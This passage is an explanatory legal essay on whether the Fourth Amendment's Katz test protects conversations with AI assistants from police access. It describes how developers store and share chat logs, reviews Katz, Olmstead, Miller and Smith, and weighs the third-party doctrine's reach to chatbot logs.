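# Does the Katz Privacy Test Protect Conversations with AI Assistants from the Police?

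## What happens to a conversation with an AI assistant, and what limits the police who want it?

US courts use the Katz test to decide whether police have carried out a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the Constitution that limits searches and seizures. It is named after Katz v. United States (1967), in which the Supreme Court protected a man's words in a public telephone booth. Under the test, a search occurs when the government intrudes on an expectation of privacy that a person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable.

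The company that runs an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, called the developer, usually stores a chat log, which is a record of the user's typed prompts and the assistant's answers. Police have begun to use these logs as evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions cases of arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism. In the prosecution over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, the government alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. When the briefing came out, no federal court seemed to have decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chat histories.

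### From the phone to the server and back

When someone types a question into ChatGPT on a phone, the app encrypts the text before sending it, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it on arrival. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, the same protection covers traffic between the company and its service providers. For business customers, OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page specifies version 1.2 or higher of TLS, the protocol that also protects online banking. The phone company or café wifi operator that carries the message can tell that the phone is contacting OpenAI, but cannot read the words.

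This encryption stops at the developer's servers. The messaging app Signal, by contrast, scrambles each message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, not Signal itself. With an AI assistant, the developer's computers are the recipient, so OpenAI and Anthropic "still have to see your question to answer it," according to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*.

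On the server, software passes the text to the model, usually along with the earlier part of the conversation, and the model builds an answer by predicting which words are most likely to come next. Ordinarily no person reads the conversation, but other programs may scan it. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, a Washington Post investigation (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), reports that OpenAI scans conversations for signs of dangerous behavior and flags some of them to human reviewers. The server sends the answer back to the phone over the encrypted connection and adds both question and answer to the log, so the user can open the same conversation the next day on a laptop.

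The log is stored on the systems of OpenAI and its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. It is encrypted there too, which protects it from someone who steals a disk or breaks into the storage, but not from the developer, which ordinarily holds the keys. Some business customers can control their own keys. Access controls and company rules limit employees' access. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to open user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Anthropic bars its employees from consumer chats by default, with exceptions where the user has agreed to share a conversation as feedback or where its safety team must review one to enforce the company's usage policy. On a workplace account, the employer's administrators may also be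 able to read the chats.

A few companies have designed AI services so that even the operator cannot read the conversations. Meta's Private Processing, which handles features such as summaries of WhatsApp messages, runs the model in an isolated part of the server whose memory stays encrypted, so that neither the cloud provider nor Meta sees the text. *OTRO* (2026), a computer-security paper that covers this design, also cites an attack on Intel's version of the underlying technology that reconstructed prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals. Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, has developed a chatbot that is also designed to keep the provider out. heise online's *Confer* article contrasts it with common chatbots, whose providers can read conversations if necessary. Police who serve an order on an operator that cannot read its users' conversations may get little readable text. These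 services are exceptions, though, and providers can usually read the logs, as with ChatGPT and Claude.

### What the developer keeps

A developer has more data on a user than the words of a conversation. The table below draws on OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (September 2026), which applies to consumer accounts. The table separates content, which is what someone said, from non-content, which is information about the account or the exchange, because the distinction matters a great deal in law.

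| Kind of data | What it includes | Content or non-content |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Prompts, answers, uploaded files, images, audio and video | Content |
| Memories | Details that the assistant carries over from one chat to later ones | Probably content |
| Connected services | Data from other services that the user links to the assistant | Depends on the data |
| Account | Name, contact details, date of birth, payment information, transaction history | Non-content |
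| Connection | IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), browser type, date and time of each request | Non-content |
| Device and location | Device name and identifiers, rough location from the IP address, GPS position if the user allows it | Non-content |

Memories probably count as content, though OpenAI does not mention them when it defines content for government requests. Its definition covers text or files that go into or come out of its services. A memory is a note about what the user said, so it is hard to see it as mere account information.

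Older online services hold much of this too, but AI companies may hold more. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarizes a talk by Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology. He pointed to the information that developers infer about users from their chats, and to AI agents, which act for users and may have access to their email, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials. He added that a government can obtain only what the company has kept and can link to a particular person. OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then normally erases them within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons.

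### What the Fourth Amendment demands of the police

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures" and sets conditions for warrants, the orders by which judges permit searches. Those conditions respond to the general warrants of the colonial period, which let officers decide where to look and what to take. Justia's *Scope of the Amendment* quotes the Supreme Court describing the Amendment as "in large part a reaction" to such warrants.

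The word "search" has a narrower meaning in law than in conversation. Police search when they physically intrude on a protected place, such as a house, to get information. Under the Katz test, they also search when they violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. An officer who obtains a chat log from a developer's server has not entered the user's home, so whether that counts as a search depends mainly on Katz.

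Once a court calls something a search, the search must be reasonable, which ordinarily means the police needed a warrant first, though there are exceptions such as consent. To get a warrant, an officer must swear to a judge who has no part in the investigation that certain facts are true. Those facts must show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the police will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. The Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* (2026) places this standard above reasonable suspicion but below proof that something is more likely true than false.

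A court can invalidate a warrant that doesn't link the crime to the place to be searched. In United States v. Wilson, a man had brandished a gun at a Waffle House, and police obtained a warrant to search his girlfriend's apartment. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the warrant was invalid because nothing in the officer's sworn statement linked the incident to the apartment. By the same reasoning, a warrant for chat logs would require some grounds to think the account holds evidence, beyond the fact that it belongs to a suspect.

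A warrant must also describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized precisely enough to prevent a general search, a requirement called particularity. In United States v. Cardwell, the warrant let agents take any business papers that were evidence of tax evasion, with no other limit. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held the warrant invalid, partly because it left agents to make the legal judgment about which papers qualified.

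A subpoena is a demand that someone hand over records. Unlike a warrant, it needs no probable cause and usually no judge's approval in advance. Oracle (2026), a software company that publishes figures on the demands it receives, defines one common type, the administrative subpoena, as an order that a government agency issues "without prior judicial oversight." A grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious criminal charges, can also issue subpoenas. The recipient may ask a court to cancel or narrow the demand, but for a chat log the recipient is the developer, and the user may not know about it. OpenAI (2026), in its policy on government requests, says it will notify the user before disclosing anything, unless the law prohibits this or the circumstances are exceptional.

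The usual remedy for an unconstitutional search is the exclusionary rule, under which the court refuses to admit what the search produced and sometimes further evidence that the police found because of it. Judges created the rule to deter police misconduct, and the Supreme Court does not regard it as a personal right of the defendant. Under the Court's good-faith exception, prosecutors can still use the evidence if the officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later turns out to be defective. A court may therefore admit a defendant's chats even if the search that produced them was unconstitutional.

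These limits restrain the government but not private companies acting on their own initiative, so a developer that chooses to scan or read its users' conversations does not conduct a search in the constitutional sense, even if the users object.

### Why it matters whether getting a chat log is a search

If a court held that obtaining a chat log from a developer is not a search, the Constitution would not require a warrant. Police could ask for a year of someone's conversations without showing probable cause, and the defendant could not use the Fourth Amendment to exclude them. Only statutes and company policy would still limit the police.

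Federal law and company policy both currently set substantial limits on police access to these conversations. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets the legal process, ranging from a subpoena to a warrant, that the government needs to compel many kinds of online providers to hand over data. OpenAI's policy is to release content to police only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent, and non-content data in response to a subpoena or court order. A detective who asks OpenAI for a conversation today will therefore probably need a warrant, whatever the Constitution requires. But Congress can amend the statute, and a company can change its policy at any time. Fourth Amendment protection is more durable because courts would likely strike down any law that tried to reduce it.

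Police access to chat logs matters because the logs reveal more about a person's thinking than a list of search terms does. Michael Price, who directs litigation at the Fourth Amendment Center of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that a chat log captures the background and the back-and-forth as well as the question, so that "there's no guessing at what your thought process is."

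A court must ask whether police conducted a search and, if they did, whether their warrant was good enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) separates these two questions in describing Chatrie v. United States, a case about phone location data. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they access such data, and it sent the case back to a lower court to consider the warrant. For chat logs, there is no authoritative answer even on whether police access is a search. The law firm Perkins Coie, reporting on a 2026 panel, calls this an open question, although the panelists thought existing precedent should protect users.

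### How chats reach the police

Police often read the chats on the user's own phone or computer without contacting the developer. Prosecutors searched the devices of Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, under a warrant and found conversations he had held with Claude about his defense to a fraud investigation. A federal judge rejected his claim that attorney-client privilege protected them.

Many people let the police search their phones. In September 2025 officers in Springfield, Missouri, woke a student named Ryan Schaefer, whom they suspected of damaging 17 cars in a campus parking lot, and he agreed to a search of his phone. Officers found messages from about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage in which he asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty. Schaefer could have refused the search, since police generally need a warrant to search a phone without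 the owner's consent, but in Price's experience most people agree. The Washington Post's review found chat logs in 12 court cases over two years, many of them from devices. The true number is surely higher, because police do not have to present in court everything they collect.

Sometimes the developer reports a user before the police ask for anything. OpenAI told the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida user who had repeatedly described to ChatGPT his plans to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. Local police arrested him in May 2026, and he pleaded guilty that August. Reports about child exploitation are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such material.

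In the remaining case, police go to the developer with a legal demand. OpenAI received 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. In the next six months, it received 146 content requests, and non-content requests rose from 224 to 620. Anthropic reported only 2 content requests and 20 non-content requests for the second half of 2025. Most of these demands start with a known account, but in September 2025 federal agents used a warrant to make OpenAI identify a user from the prompts he had typed. The law on searching a suspect's phone is comparatively well settled. The open question here is what the Fourth Amendment requires when police want the log that the developer holds.

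## What did Katz v. United States decide?

Charles Katz was a bookmaker who did business from a public telephone booth in Los Angeles. Federal law made it a crime for anyone in the betting business to send bets or betting information by telephone across state lines. FBI agents watching Katz noticed that he used the booth for a few minutes at about the same time each morning, so they taped a microphone to the outside and switched it on when he stepped in. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Katz v. United States* (1967) describes six recordings of about three minutes each, which captured only his end of the calls. The microphone picked up somebody else once, and the agents did not listen to that part.

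Although the agents had no warrant, the trial court admitted the recordings and convicted Katz. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction because the agents had made "no physical entrance into the area occupied by" him.

### The old rule: no entry, no search

The Ninth Circuit was following precedent dating back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), in which federal officers had tapped the telephones of a Seattle liquor-smuggling ring for nearly five months. They attached the wires in the basement of an office building and in the streets near the defendants' houses, without trespassing on anyone's property.

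Chief Justice Taft, writing for a closely divided Court, held that this was not a search. He read the Fourth Amendment as covering material things (a person, a house, papers, effects), and the officers had only listened, without entering a house or taking an object. He reasoned that someone who installs a telephone intends to project his voice to people outside. The Court had long protected sealed letters in the mail, which also leave the house, but Taft distinguished them from calls because a letter is itself a paper, and the government carried it under a legal monopoly and had promised to keep it closed. Justice Brandeis, in dissent, saw no real difference between a sealed letter and a private call, and predicted that the government might one day reproduce a person's papers in court "without removing papers from secret drawers."

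The Supreme Court went further in *Goldman v. United States* (1942). Agents investigating a bankruptcy fraud had entered a lawyer's office at night and planted a listening device in the wall, but it failed. They then went next door and held a detectaphone, a very sensitive receiver, against the wall. The defendants argued that a man talking in his own office, unlike a man on the telephone, does not send his voice outside the room. The Court found this distinction too fine to be practical and refused to overrule *Olmstead*.

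The old rule had little to do with privacy, as Silverman v. United States (1961) showed. The law professor Orin Kerr recounts the case in *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025). Police in Washington, DC pushed a "spike mike," a microphone with a long metal rod, through a crack in the wall between two row houses. The rod crossed the midpoint of the wall by a fraction of an inch and touched a heating duct, which carried sound from the whole house. The Court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment because the rod had entered the defendants' premises. If the rod had stopped slightly short, the officers would have acted legally. The FBI's microphone in Katz sat on the outside of the booth, so the old rule favored the government.

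### Why the Court protected the booth

Justice Potter Stewart, writing for seven justices, reversed Katz's conviction. Justice Black dissented, and Justice Marshall took no part. Both sides had argued about whether a telephone booth was a "constitutionally protected area." Stewart thought this was the wrong question, because "the Fourth Amendment protects people, not places." He wrote that the Amendment doesn't protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public, even at home, but may protect what he tries to keep private, even in a place open to the public.

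The government pointed out that the booth was partly glass, so Katz was visible from outside. Stewart replied that Katz had gone in to keep out "the uninvited ear," not the eye. Someone who enters a booth, "shuts the door behind him, and pays the toll" is entitled to assume that his words will not be broadcast to the world. The closed door showed that Katz wanted to exclude listeners. *Katz as Originalism* (Kerr, 2022) explains that the toll matters for a different reason, because a caller who occupied the booth and paid for the call made it his own space for a few minutes.

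Finally, Stewart wrote that leaving such calls unprotected would ignore the "vital role" that public telephones had taken on in people's private conversations. This argument does not depend on Katz's conduct, such as closing the booth door or paying for the call, so it is the easiest part of the opinion to apply to a newer technology.

Stewart found that Katz was entitled to rely on the privacy of the booth, but there had been no physical entry. He held that later decisions had eroded Olmstead and Goldman so much that they no longer controlled, and that it made no constitutional difference whether the microphone penetrated the wall. His main support was Silverman, where the Court had declined to decide whether the officers had committed a technical trespass under local property law. Silverman was weak support because, as *The Two Tests of Search Law* points out, it replaced property law with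 a test of physical intrusion, the requirement that Stewart was abandoning.

The better reason for dropping the physical intrusion requirement is one Justice Murphy had already given in his Goldman dissent: devices could now pick up from outside a room what officers once had to enter it to get. Justice Harlan, concurring in Katz, called the requirement "bad physics as well as bad law."

### Why the agents' restraint did not help

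Having found that the recording was a search, the Court still had to decide whether it was lawful. The government argued that its agents had acted as a judge would have wanted. They had waited until they had strong evidence that Katz was using the telephone for gambling, recorded only during his short visits, and avoided other people's conversations. Stewart accepted this account and agreed that a judge could properly have authorized the surveillance.

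The Court reversed the conviction because the agents had set those limits themselves. No judge had reviewed their evidence beforehand or issued an order limiting what they could record, and they did not have to report afterwards what they had taken. If officers could skip these steps whenever they showed restraint, Stewart reasoned, people would be secure "only in the discretion of the police." By the same logic, if the Fourth Amendment protects chat logs, a detective could not avoid the warrant requirement by asking a developer for a single day's messages instead of a year's.

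The government also argued that the agents had relied on Olmstead and Goldman, which were still good law when they made the recordings. Stewart refused to approve their conduct after the fact. (The good-faith exception, which might now help agents in that position, did not yet exist.) He also refused the government's request to create a new exception to the warrant requirement for telephone booths, and found that none of the existing exceptions applied. Officers may search someone they are arresting, or act without a warrant in hot pursuit, but secret recording over several days is neither. They may also search with consent, but eavesdropping depends on the suspect not knowing about it.

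### Where the two-part test came from

The phrase "reasonable expectation of privacy" comes from Harlan's short concurrence, not from Stewart's majority opinion, which Harlan also joined. Harlan agreed that the Amendment protects people, but thought deciding how much protection they get usually "requires reference to a 'place.'" He drew two requirements from earlier cases. The person must have "exhibited an actual (subjective) expectation of privacy," and the expectation must be "one that society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable.'"

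Harlan illustrated both parts. People expect privacy at home, but an object they leave in plain view of outsiders fails the first part because they have shown no intention of keeping it to themselves. A conversation in the open fails the second because expecting that nobody will overhear it would be unreasonable. A booth with its door shut, which Harlan called "a temporarily private place," passes both.

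No other justice joined this opinion, so it was not binding. For some years the Court had no settled test. In Alderman v. United States (1969), it treated the privacy rule of Katz and the intrusion rule of Silverman as separate grounds for finding a search. By the late 1970s it was treating Harlan's version of the Katz test as the only one, and majority opinions such as Smith v. Maryland (1979) stated its two parts as law.

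In United States v. Jones (2012), where officers had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, the Supreme Court added a second test based on physical intrusion. Lower courts disagree about what Jones means. Some read it as a rule about trespass law, which can include electronic interference with someone's property. Kerr's *The Two Tests of Search Law* notes that on this reading, collecting a suspect's email from an internet provider could be a search even without Katz. The paper argues that the Court revived only the older rule against physical intrusion. The cases since Jones support that view, so protection for chat logs depends on Katz.

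### Does it matter what the person actually expected?

The first part of Harlan's test seems to have little effect in practice. Kerr (2014), in *Katz Has Only One Step*, calls it a "phantom doctrine." He studied judicial decisions from 2012 that applied Katz and found that most did not mention subjective expectations. Those that did usually mentioned them without applying the first part, and where a court did apply it, it made no difference to the result.

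Kerr argues in *Katz as Originalism* that Harlan meant the first part of his test more narrowly than its words now suggest. On Kerr's reading, the law protects a space only if it is closed to outside observation. A homeowner who leaves the curtains open has exposed the room, whatever he believed about passers-by. A court can decide this from his conduct, without guessing at his state of mind.

If the test really depended on what people believed, a government could also manipulate it easily. In a footnote to Smith v. Maryland, which Kerr discusses in an earlier blog post, *Do Subjective Expectations of Privacy Matter in Fourth Amendment Law?*, the Court imagined the government announcing on national television that officers would now enter homes without warrants. Viewers would stop expecting privacy at home, but the Court did not think they would lose their rights as a result. It said that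 judges in such a case should ask a "normative" question, one about what ought to be so. A case about chat logs is therefore unlikely to depend on whether a particular user had heard that OpenAI reviews some conversations. Courts will probably concentrate on the second part of the test.

### Reasonable in whose eyes?

The second part can be read in two ways. On an empirical reading, "reasonable" describes what people actually expect, so surveys could help answer the question. On a normative reading, it describes what people are entitled to expect, which judges must decide from precedent and principle.

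Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood (2025) observe in *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence* that courts have traditionally taken the normative approach. Vitiello (2018) thinks the Katz majority almost certainly did not mean to ask what ordinary people believe. In United States v. Jacobsen (1984), the Court distinguished a protected privacy interest from "the mere expectation, however well justified," that the authorities will not learn certain facts. A burglar working at night in an empty street may have every reason to expect that nobody will see him, but the law does not protect that expectation.

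Jacobi and Jaeger (2025) defend the empirical reading in *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, arguing that judges are likely to mistake their own expectations for society's and should rely on research instead. They have a point, because, as they note, surveys going back to 1993 have found gaps between what courts rule and what people expect. A judge who claims to describe society's views while relying only on intuition is making a factual claim without evidence.

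Critics also call the test circular because people expect privacy where the Supreme Court has told them they have it, so the Court would be relying on its own decisions. Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tested this and concluded that the Court's rulings do not change what most people expect. Kerr finds that plausible, since few people follow Fourth Amendment decisions, but denies that the test ever required polling the public. In his view, "reasonable expectation of privacy" is a legal term of art, and judges should use it to identify the modern equivalent of an officer physically entering a private space.

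Katz itself fits the normative reading better. Stewart wrote that the caller was "entitled to assume" privacy, and he cited no evidence about what callers assumed. Such evidence might not have helped Katz. *The Eavesdroppers*, a 1959 book that Kerr cites, discussed public fears of wiretapping, including in phone booths. A caller who knew the law in 1965 would also have known that agents could lawfully listen from outside the booth. The Court protected Katz despite these reasons to expect eavesdropping. News reports about AI chats turning up in court may well lower users' expectations of privacy, which could weaken their constitutional protection on an empirical reading but should not on a normative one.

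### Justice Black's dissent

Justice Hugo Black thought that the whole inquiry had no basis in the Constitution. The Amendment lists "persons, houses, papers, and effects," which to him meant tangible things that officers can search or seize, not conversations. A warrant must also describe particularly what officers will take, and he asked how anyone could describe a conversation that had not yet happened. He argued that new technology did not justify the majority's reading, because eavesdropping was an old practice that English law already condemned. The men who wrote the Amendment knew about it and could have banned it. Black accused the majority of substituting the word "privacy" for the text, and of acting as "a continuously functioning constitutional convention."

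Black was right that the majority had overstated how far earlier cases had eroded Olmstead and Goldman, since Silverman had expressly declined to reconsider them. His textual argument is weaker. Kerr answers that the agents searched the booth, which was tangible, and that the conversation was only what they found there. Black's objection that a warrant cannot describe a future conversation would also be weaker against protecting a chat log, which already exists when police ask for it and which a warrant can describe. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have both since made his broader complaint that the test lacks a basis in the text.

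### What Katz left undecided

The Court did not require a warrant for every recording of a private conversation, and it expressly left open whether some other safeguard might be enough in national security cases. Justice White would have let the President or the Attorney General authorize such surveillance without a judge's approval. Justice Douglas replied that neither of them could be neutral in cases involving spies.

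The decision also did not protect people from those they choose to talk to. White noted that it left standing earlier cases in which suspects had confided in government informants, some of whom carried hidden recorders or transmitters. He wrote that anyone who speaks to another person takes the risk that the listener "will make public what he has heard." Katz won because the FBI was not a party to his calls. If the man at the other end had gone to the agents and repeated everything, those earlier cases would have let them use it.

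The case also concerned a live conversation that the FBI recorded itself, so the justices did not have to consider requests for records that the telephone company already held, such as a list of the numbers Katz had dialed. Stewart's remark that the Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public" left room to argue that customers expose such information to the company. The Court later accepted a version of that argument for bank records in United States v. Miller (1976) and for dialed numbers in Smith v. Maryland (1979).

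## Why are bank records and dialed numbers unprotected, and would that rule reach chat logs?

In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled against the customers in two cases about records that companies held on them. Under the resulting rule, called the third-party doctrine, a person generally has no reasonable expectation of privacy in information voluntarily given to someone else, such as a bank. A developer that stores chat logs also holds records about its customers, so a prosecutor who wanted the logs without a warrant would start with these two cases.

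### Miller's checks

In December 1972 a deputy sheriff in Georgia, acting on a tip, stopped a van carrying equipment for making whiskey. Three weeks later, firemen fighting a fire at a warehouse rented by Mitch Miller found a 7,500-gallon distillery inside. Federal agents took grand jury subpoenas to the presidents of Miller's two banks, demanding all records of his accounts for nearly four months. A court clerk had issued the subpoenas in blank and prosecutors had filled them in, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Miller* (1976). The banks did not tell Miller. One gave the agents a deposit slip and one or two checks, and the other gave them copies of all his records for the period. At trial, prosecutors used the checks to prove that he had rented the van and bought radio equipment, sheet metal and pipe.

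The Fifth Circuit reversed Miller's conviction. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep copies of customers' checks, and the appeals court thought the government had evaded the Fourth Amendment by forcing banks to make copies and then collecting them with defective subpoenas. The Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two. Justice Powell wrote that the papers were the banks' own business records, which Miller neither owned nor possessed, and that each bank was a party to the transactions they recorded.

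Miller replied that the records were copies of personal papers he had given the banks for a limited purpose. Powell therefore applied Katz by considering what kind of documents they were. Even the original checks, he wrote, were "not confidential communications but negotiable instruments to be used in commercial transactions." (A negotiable instrument is a written order or promise to pay that one person can pass to another.) All the documents, including the deposit slips and financial statements, contained only information that Miller had chosen to give the banks and that their employees saw in their routine work.

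Powell then extended the rule about government informants, which Katz had left standing, to a depositor and his bank. The depositor takes the risk that the bank will tell the government, even if he gave the bank the information in confidence and for a limited purpose. Since Miller had no protected interest, it did not matter whether the subpoenas were defective or that the banks had not told him about them, though Powell called the banks' silence "unattractive."

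He left two questions open in footnotes. The Court did not address legal privileges, such as the one between lawyer and client. It also did not address officials using unreviewed discretion to make wide-ranging inquiries into the intimate areas of someone's life, because these subpoenas were "narrowly directed." That description is generous, since the subpoenas demanded every record of a man's accounts, and it would fit four months of someone's conversations even less well.

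Justice Brennan's dissent adopted the reasoning of Burrows v. Superior Court (1974), in which the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously for a bank customer under an almost identical clause of the state constitution. The California court said that customers expect a bank to use their information for banking, that they have little real choice about opening an account, and that their records together amount to "a virtual current biography." Justice Marshall thought the Act itself was unconstitutional because it made banks seize customers' records without a warrant. Two years earlier the Court had rejected customers' challenge on this ground as premature, and he complained that it was now rejecting the challenge as too late.

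### Smith's telephone

In March 1976 a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore. She described him and a 1975 Monte Carlo to the police, then began getting threatening and obscene calls from a man who said he was the robber. During one call he asked her to step onto her porch, and she saw the car move slowly past. Police traced a matching car to Michael Lee Smith. Without a warrant or court order, they asked the telephone company to install a pen register at its central offices to record the numbers dialed from his home phone. It recorded a call to McDonough's home, which helped the police get a warrant to search Smith's house, where they found a phone book with a page turned down at her name.

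In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–3 that police use of a pen register was not a search. Justice Powell took no part. Justice Blackmun's majority opinion first compared the device with the microphone in *Katz*, which had picked up the caller's words. The pen register recorded only the numbers dialed and could not even show whether anyone had answered, so Smith had to claim that the numbers alone were private.

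Blackmun doubted that callers expect the numbers they dial to stay private. They know they must send the number to the phone company to be connected, and they see their long-distance calls listed on their bills. Calling from home might keep Smith's conversation private, but not the number he dialed. Even if Smith expected the number to stay secret, Blackmun wrote, that expectation was unreasonable under Miller because Smith had voluntarily given the number to the company and so "assumed the risk" that the company would tell the police.

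Smith also made two arguments that an AI user might make today. He first argued that a machine, not a person, had handled his call. But he had conceded that he would have no claim if a human operator had connected it, and Blackmun would not reach a different result merely because the company had automated the job. Smith also argued that the company did not usually record local calls. Blackmun answered that it had the equipment to record them and was free to do so. Otherwise, he wrote, a private company's billing practices would decide which calls the Constitution covered, making "a crazy quilt of the Fourth Amendment."

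Justice Stewart, who had written the Katz opinion and joined the majority in Miller, dissented in Smith v. Maryland. He pointed out that the telephone company also carries the caller's voice and can record or overhear it, yet Katz protected the voice. He added that a list of dialed numbers has a kind of content, since it identifies the people and places someone calls.

Marshall argued that people assume a risk only if they have some choice about it, and they could not realistically give up the telephone. He also argued that someone who gives a fact to a company for one purpose need not expect the company to release it for another. If warning people of a risk were enough to remove their protection, he wrote, the government could end the privacy of letters by announcing that it would read random samples of the mail.

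The majority had partly anticipated this objection in its fifth footnote, which includes the example of the televised announcement about entering homes. Blackmun also imagined a refugee from a totalitarian country who wrongly assumes that American police are listening to his calls. He thought a normative inquiry was proper in such cases, where outside influences have "conditioned" people to expect no privacy. Marshall complained that the majority never explained when that inquiry applies or why it did not apply to Smith. The question could come up with chat logs, because a user may expect little privacy after reading a developer's warning that it sometimes gives data to police. A court could decide either way whether the footnote covers such a warning. Unlike the televised announcement, the warning comes from a private company, but the company gives it because the government can demand the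 data.

### Is the rule defensible?

Kerr, in *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine* (2009), concedes that the Court never explained the rule properly. Saying that people "assume the risk" only restates the result, since they run that risk only if the Constitution does not protect them. He instead defends the rule on the ground that technology lets criminals hide what they once had to do in public. Before telephones, someone like Smith had to travel to his victim's house, and an officer could follow him on public streets without a warrant. What the officer saw might provide probable cause to search the suspect's home. With a telephone, a stalker can stay indoors, where the officer cannot watch him. If the Fourth Amendment also protected the record of the call, police would need probable cause to see any of the crime, and they would often have no way to establish it.

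On this view, the pen register gave the police roughly what they would have learned by following Smith's car. Checks likewise replaced trips to fetch and deliver cash, though Kerr admits the point is harder to see in Miller. He presents the third-party doctrine as the counterpart of Katz, arguing that if Fourth Amendment protection should not shrink when technology exposes what used to be hidden, it also should not grow when technology hides what used to be in the open.

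He also values the rule's clarity. Courts may exclude evidence if officers break the rules, so officers need to know the rules in advance. Under the doctrine, they need to know only where information is now, not how it got there. A letter is protected in the mail, but once the recipient has opened it and left it on a desk, the sender has no rights in it and the police can treat it like any other paper in the room. Finally, he would base the doctrine on consent, since a person who tells someone a fact allows them to repeat it. Other law, such as statutes and privileges, can deal with abuses.

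Most scholars disagree with him, and by his own account more than a dozen state supreme courts have rejected the doctrine under their own constitutions. Jim Harper, writing for the Cato Institute, objected that internet providers, search engines and payment systems now log vast amounts of what people do, and that the doctrine lets police read it all without a warrant. This seriously weakens the comparison with following a car, because an officer must spend a day tailing a suspect to learn what that one person did that day, whereas company records already cover everybody, including people nobody suspected at the time. The consent theory looks weaker still. Miller never agreed that the banks could show his checks to federal agents, and he did not find out in time to object. Burdette argues in *Post-Carpenter Confusion to Post-Chatrie Clarity* (2026) that the doctrine suited only a world in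 which people had a meaningful choice about giving information to companies.

Kerr's argument about technology is the best defense of the result in Smith, but he recognizes that it does not extend to what people say. Someone watching the street can see one person visit another but cannot hear them talk indoors. Protecting the words of a telephone call therefore hides nothing that used to be public, and he concludes that the doctrine leaves Katz intact.

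### The case for applying the doctrine to chat logs

A prosecutor could still make a strong argument that Miller and Smith cover AI conversations. The user chooses to type a question and send it. The defendant in Smith lost even though he could hardly have managed without a telephone, and most people can still manage without a chatbot. The developer is also the final recipient of the prompt, which its computers answer, while the telephone company in Katz only carried the caller's words to somebody else. If the sender of a letter loses his rights in it when it reaches the addressee, the same could be true of a prompt.

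The developer also does more than store the conversation. Justice Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), argued that Google was "no neutral custodian" of its users' location data because it could use the data for its own purposes, such as targeted advertising. He compared Google to the bank in *Miller*, which was a party to its customers' transactions. This argument is stronger against a chatbot user because the developer's system wrote half of the log. OpenAI also trains its models on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and scans them for signs of danger.

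Alito also noted that Google warned its users that it might share their location data with law enforcement. AI companies give similar warnings. OpenAI has said that it may contact police if its reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others," according to TechSpot. The judge in Bradley Heppner's case relied partly on such terms in ruling that his conversations with Claude were not privileged. The judge reasoned that the conversations were not confidential because consumer AI platforms may keep users' data, train on it and share it with regulators or others, according to the business news site PYMNTS. That ruling concerned attorney-client privilege, which has its own requirements, but it shows how a judge might use a developer's policy against a user.

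The user cannot easily argue that a conversation is protected because nobody at the company read it, since the Court in Smith treated exposure to the company's machines as enough to remove protection. A prosecutor could also cite Commonwealth v. Kurtz (2025), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, sees the case as a sign that some courts still apply the third-party doctrine aggressively to digital data. Kurtz is the closest authority supporting the government, though it came before the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in Chatrie and does not bind federal courts on the Fourth Amendment.

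### How that case fares against Miller and Smith

In Miller, Powell gave two reasons for denying protection: the checks were commercial instruments, and the depositor had exposed the information to the banks. That reasoning is narrower than the prosecutor's argument, which treats Miller as a rule about anything a customer gives a company. Several people have to handle a check for it to work, but ChatGPT can answer a question about a medical symptom or a failing marriage with only the developer's computers processing it. Such a question is much closer to a "confidential communication," which Powell said a check was not.

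This distinction does not explain why Miller's deposit slips and financial statements, which were not negotiable instruments, also received no protection. Powell relied on exposure alone for those, and Blackmun did not mention the nature of the documents when he restated the rule in Smith. A judge who wants a broad rule can rely on that language. But neither case involved a private conversation, so a court could limit the language to the kinds of records in those cases.

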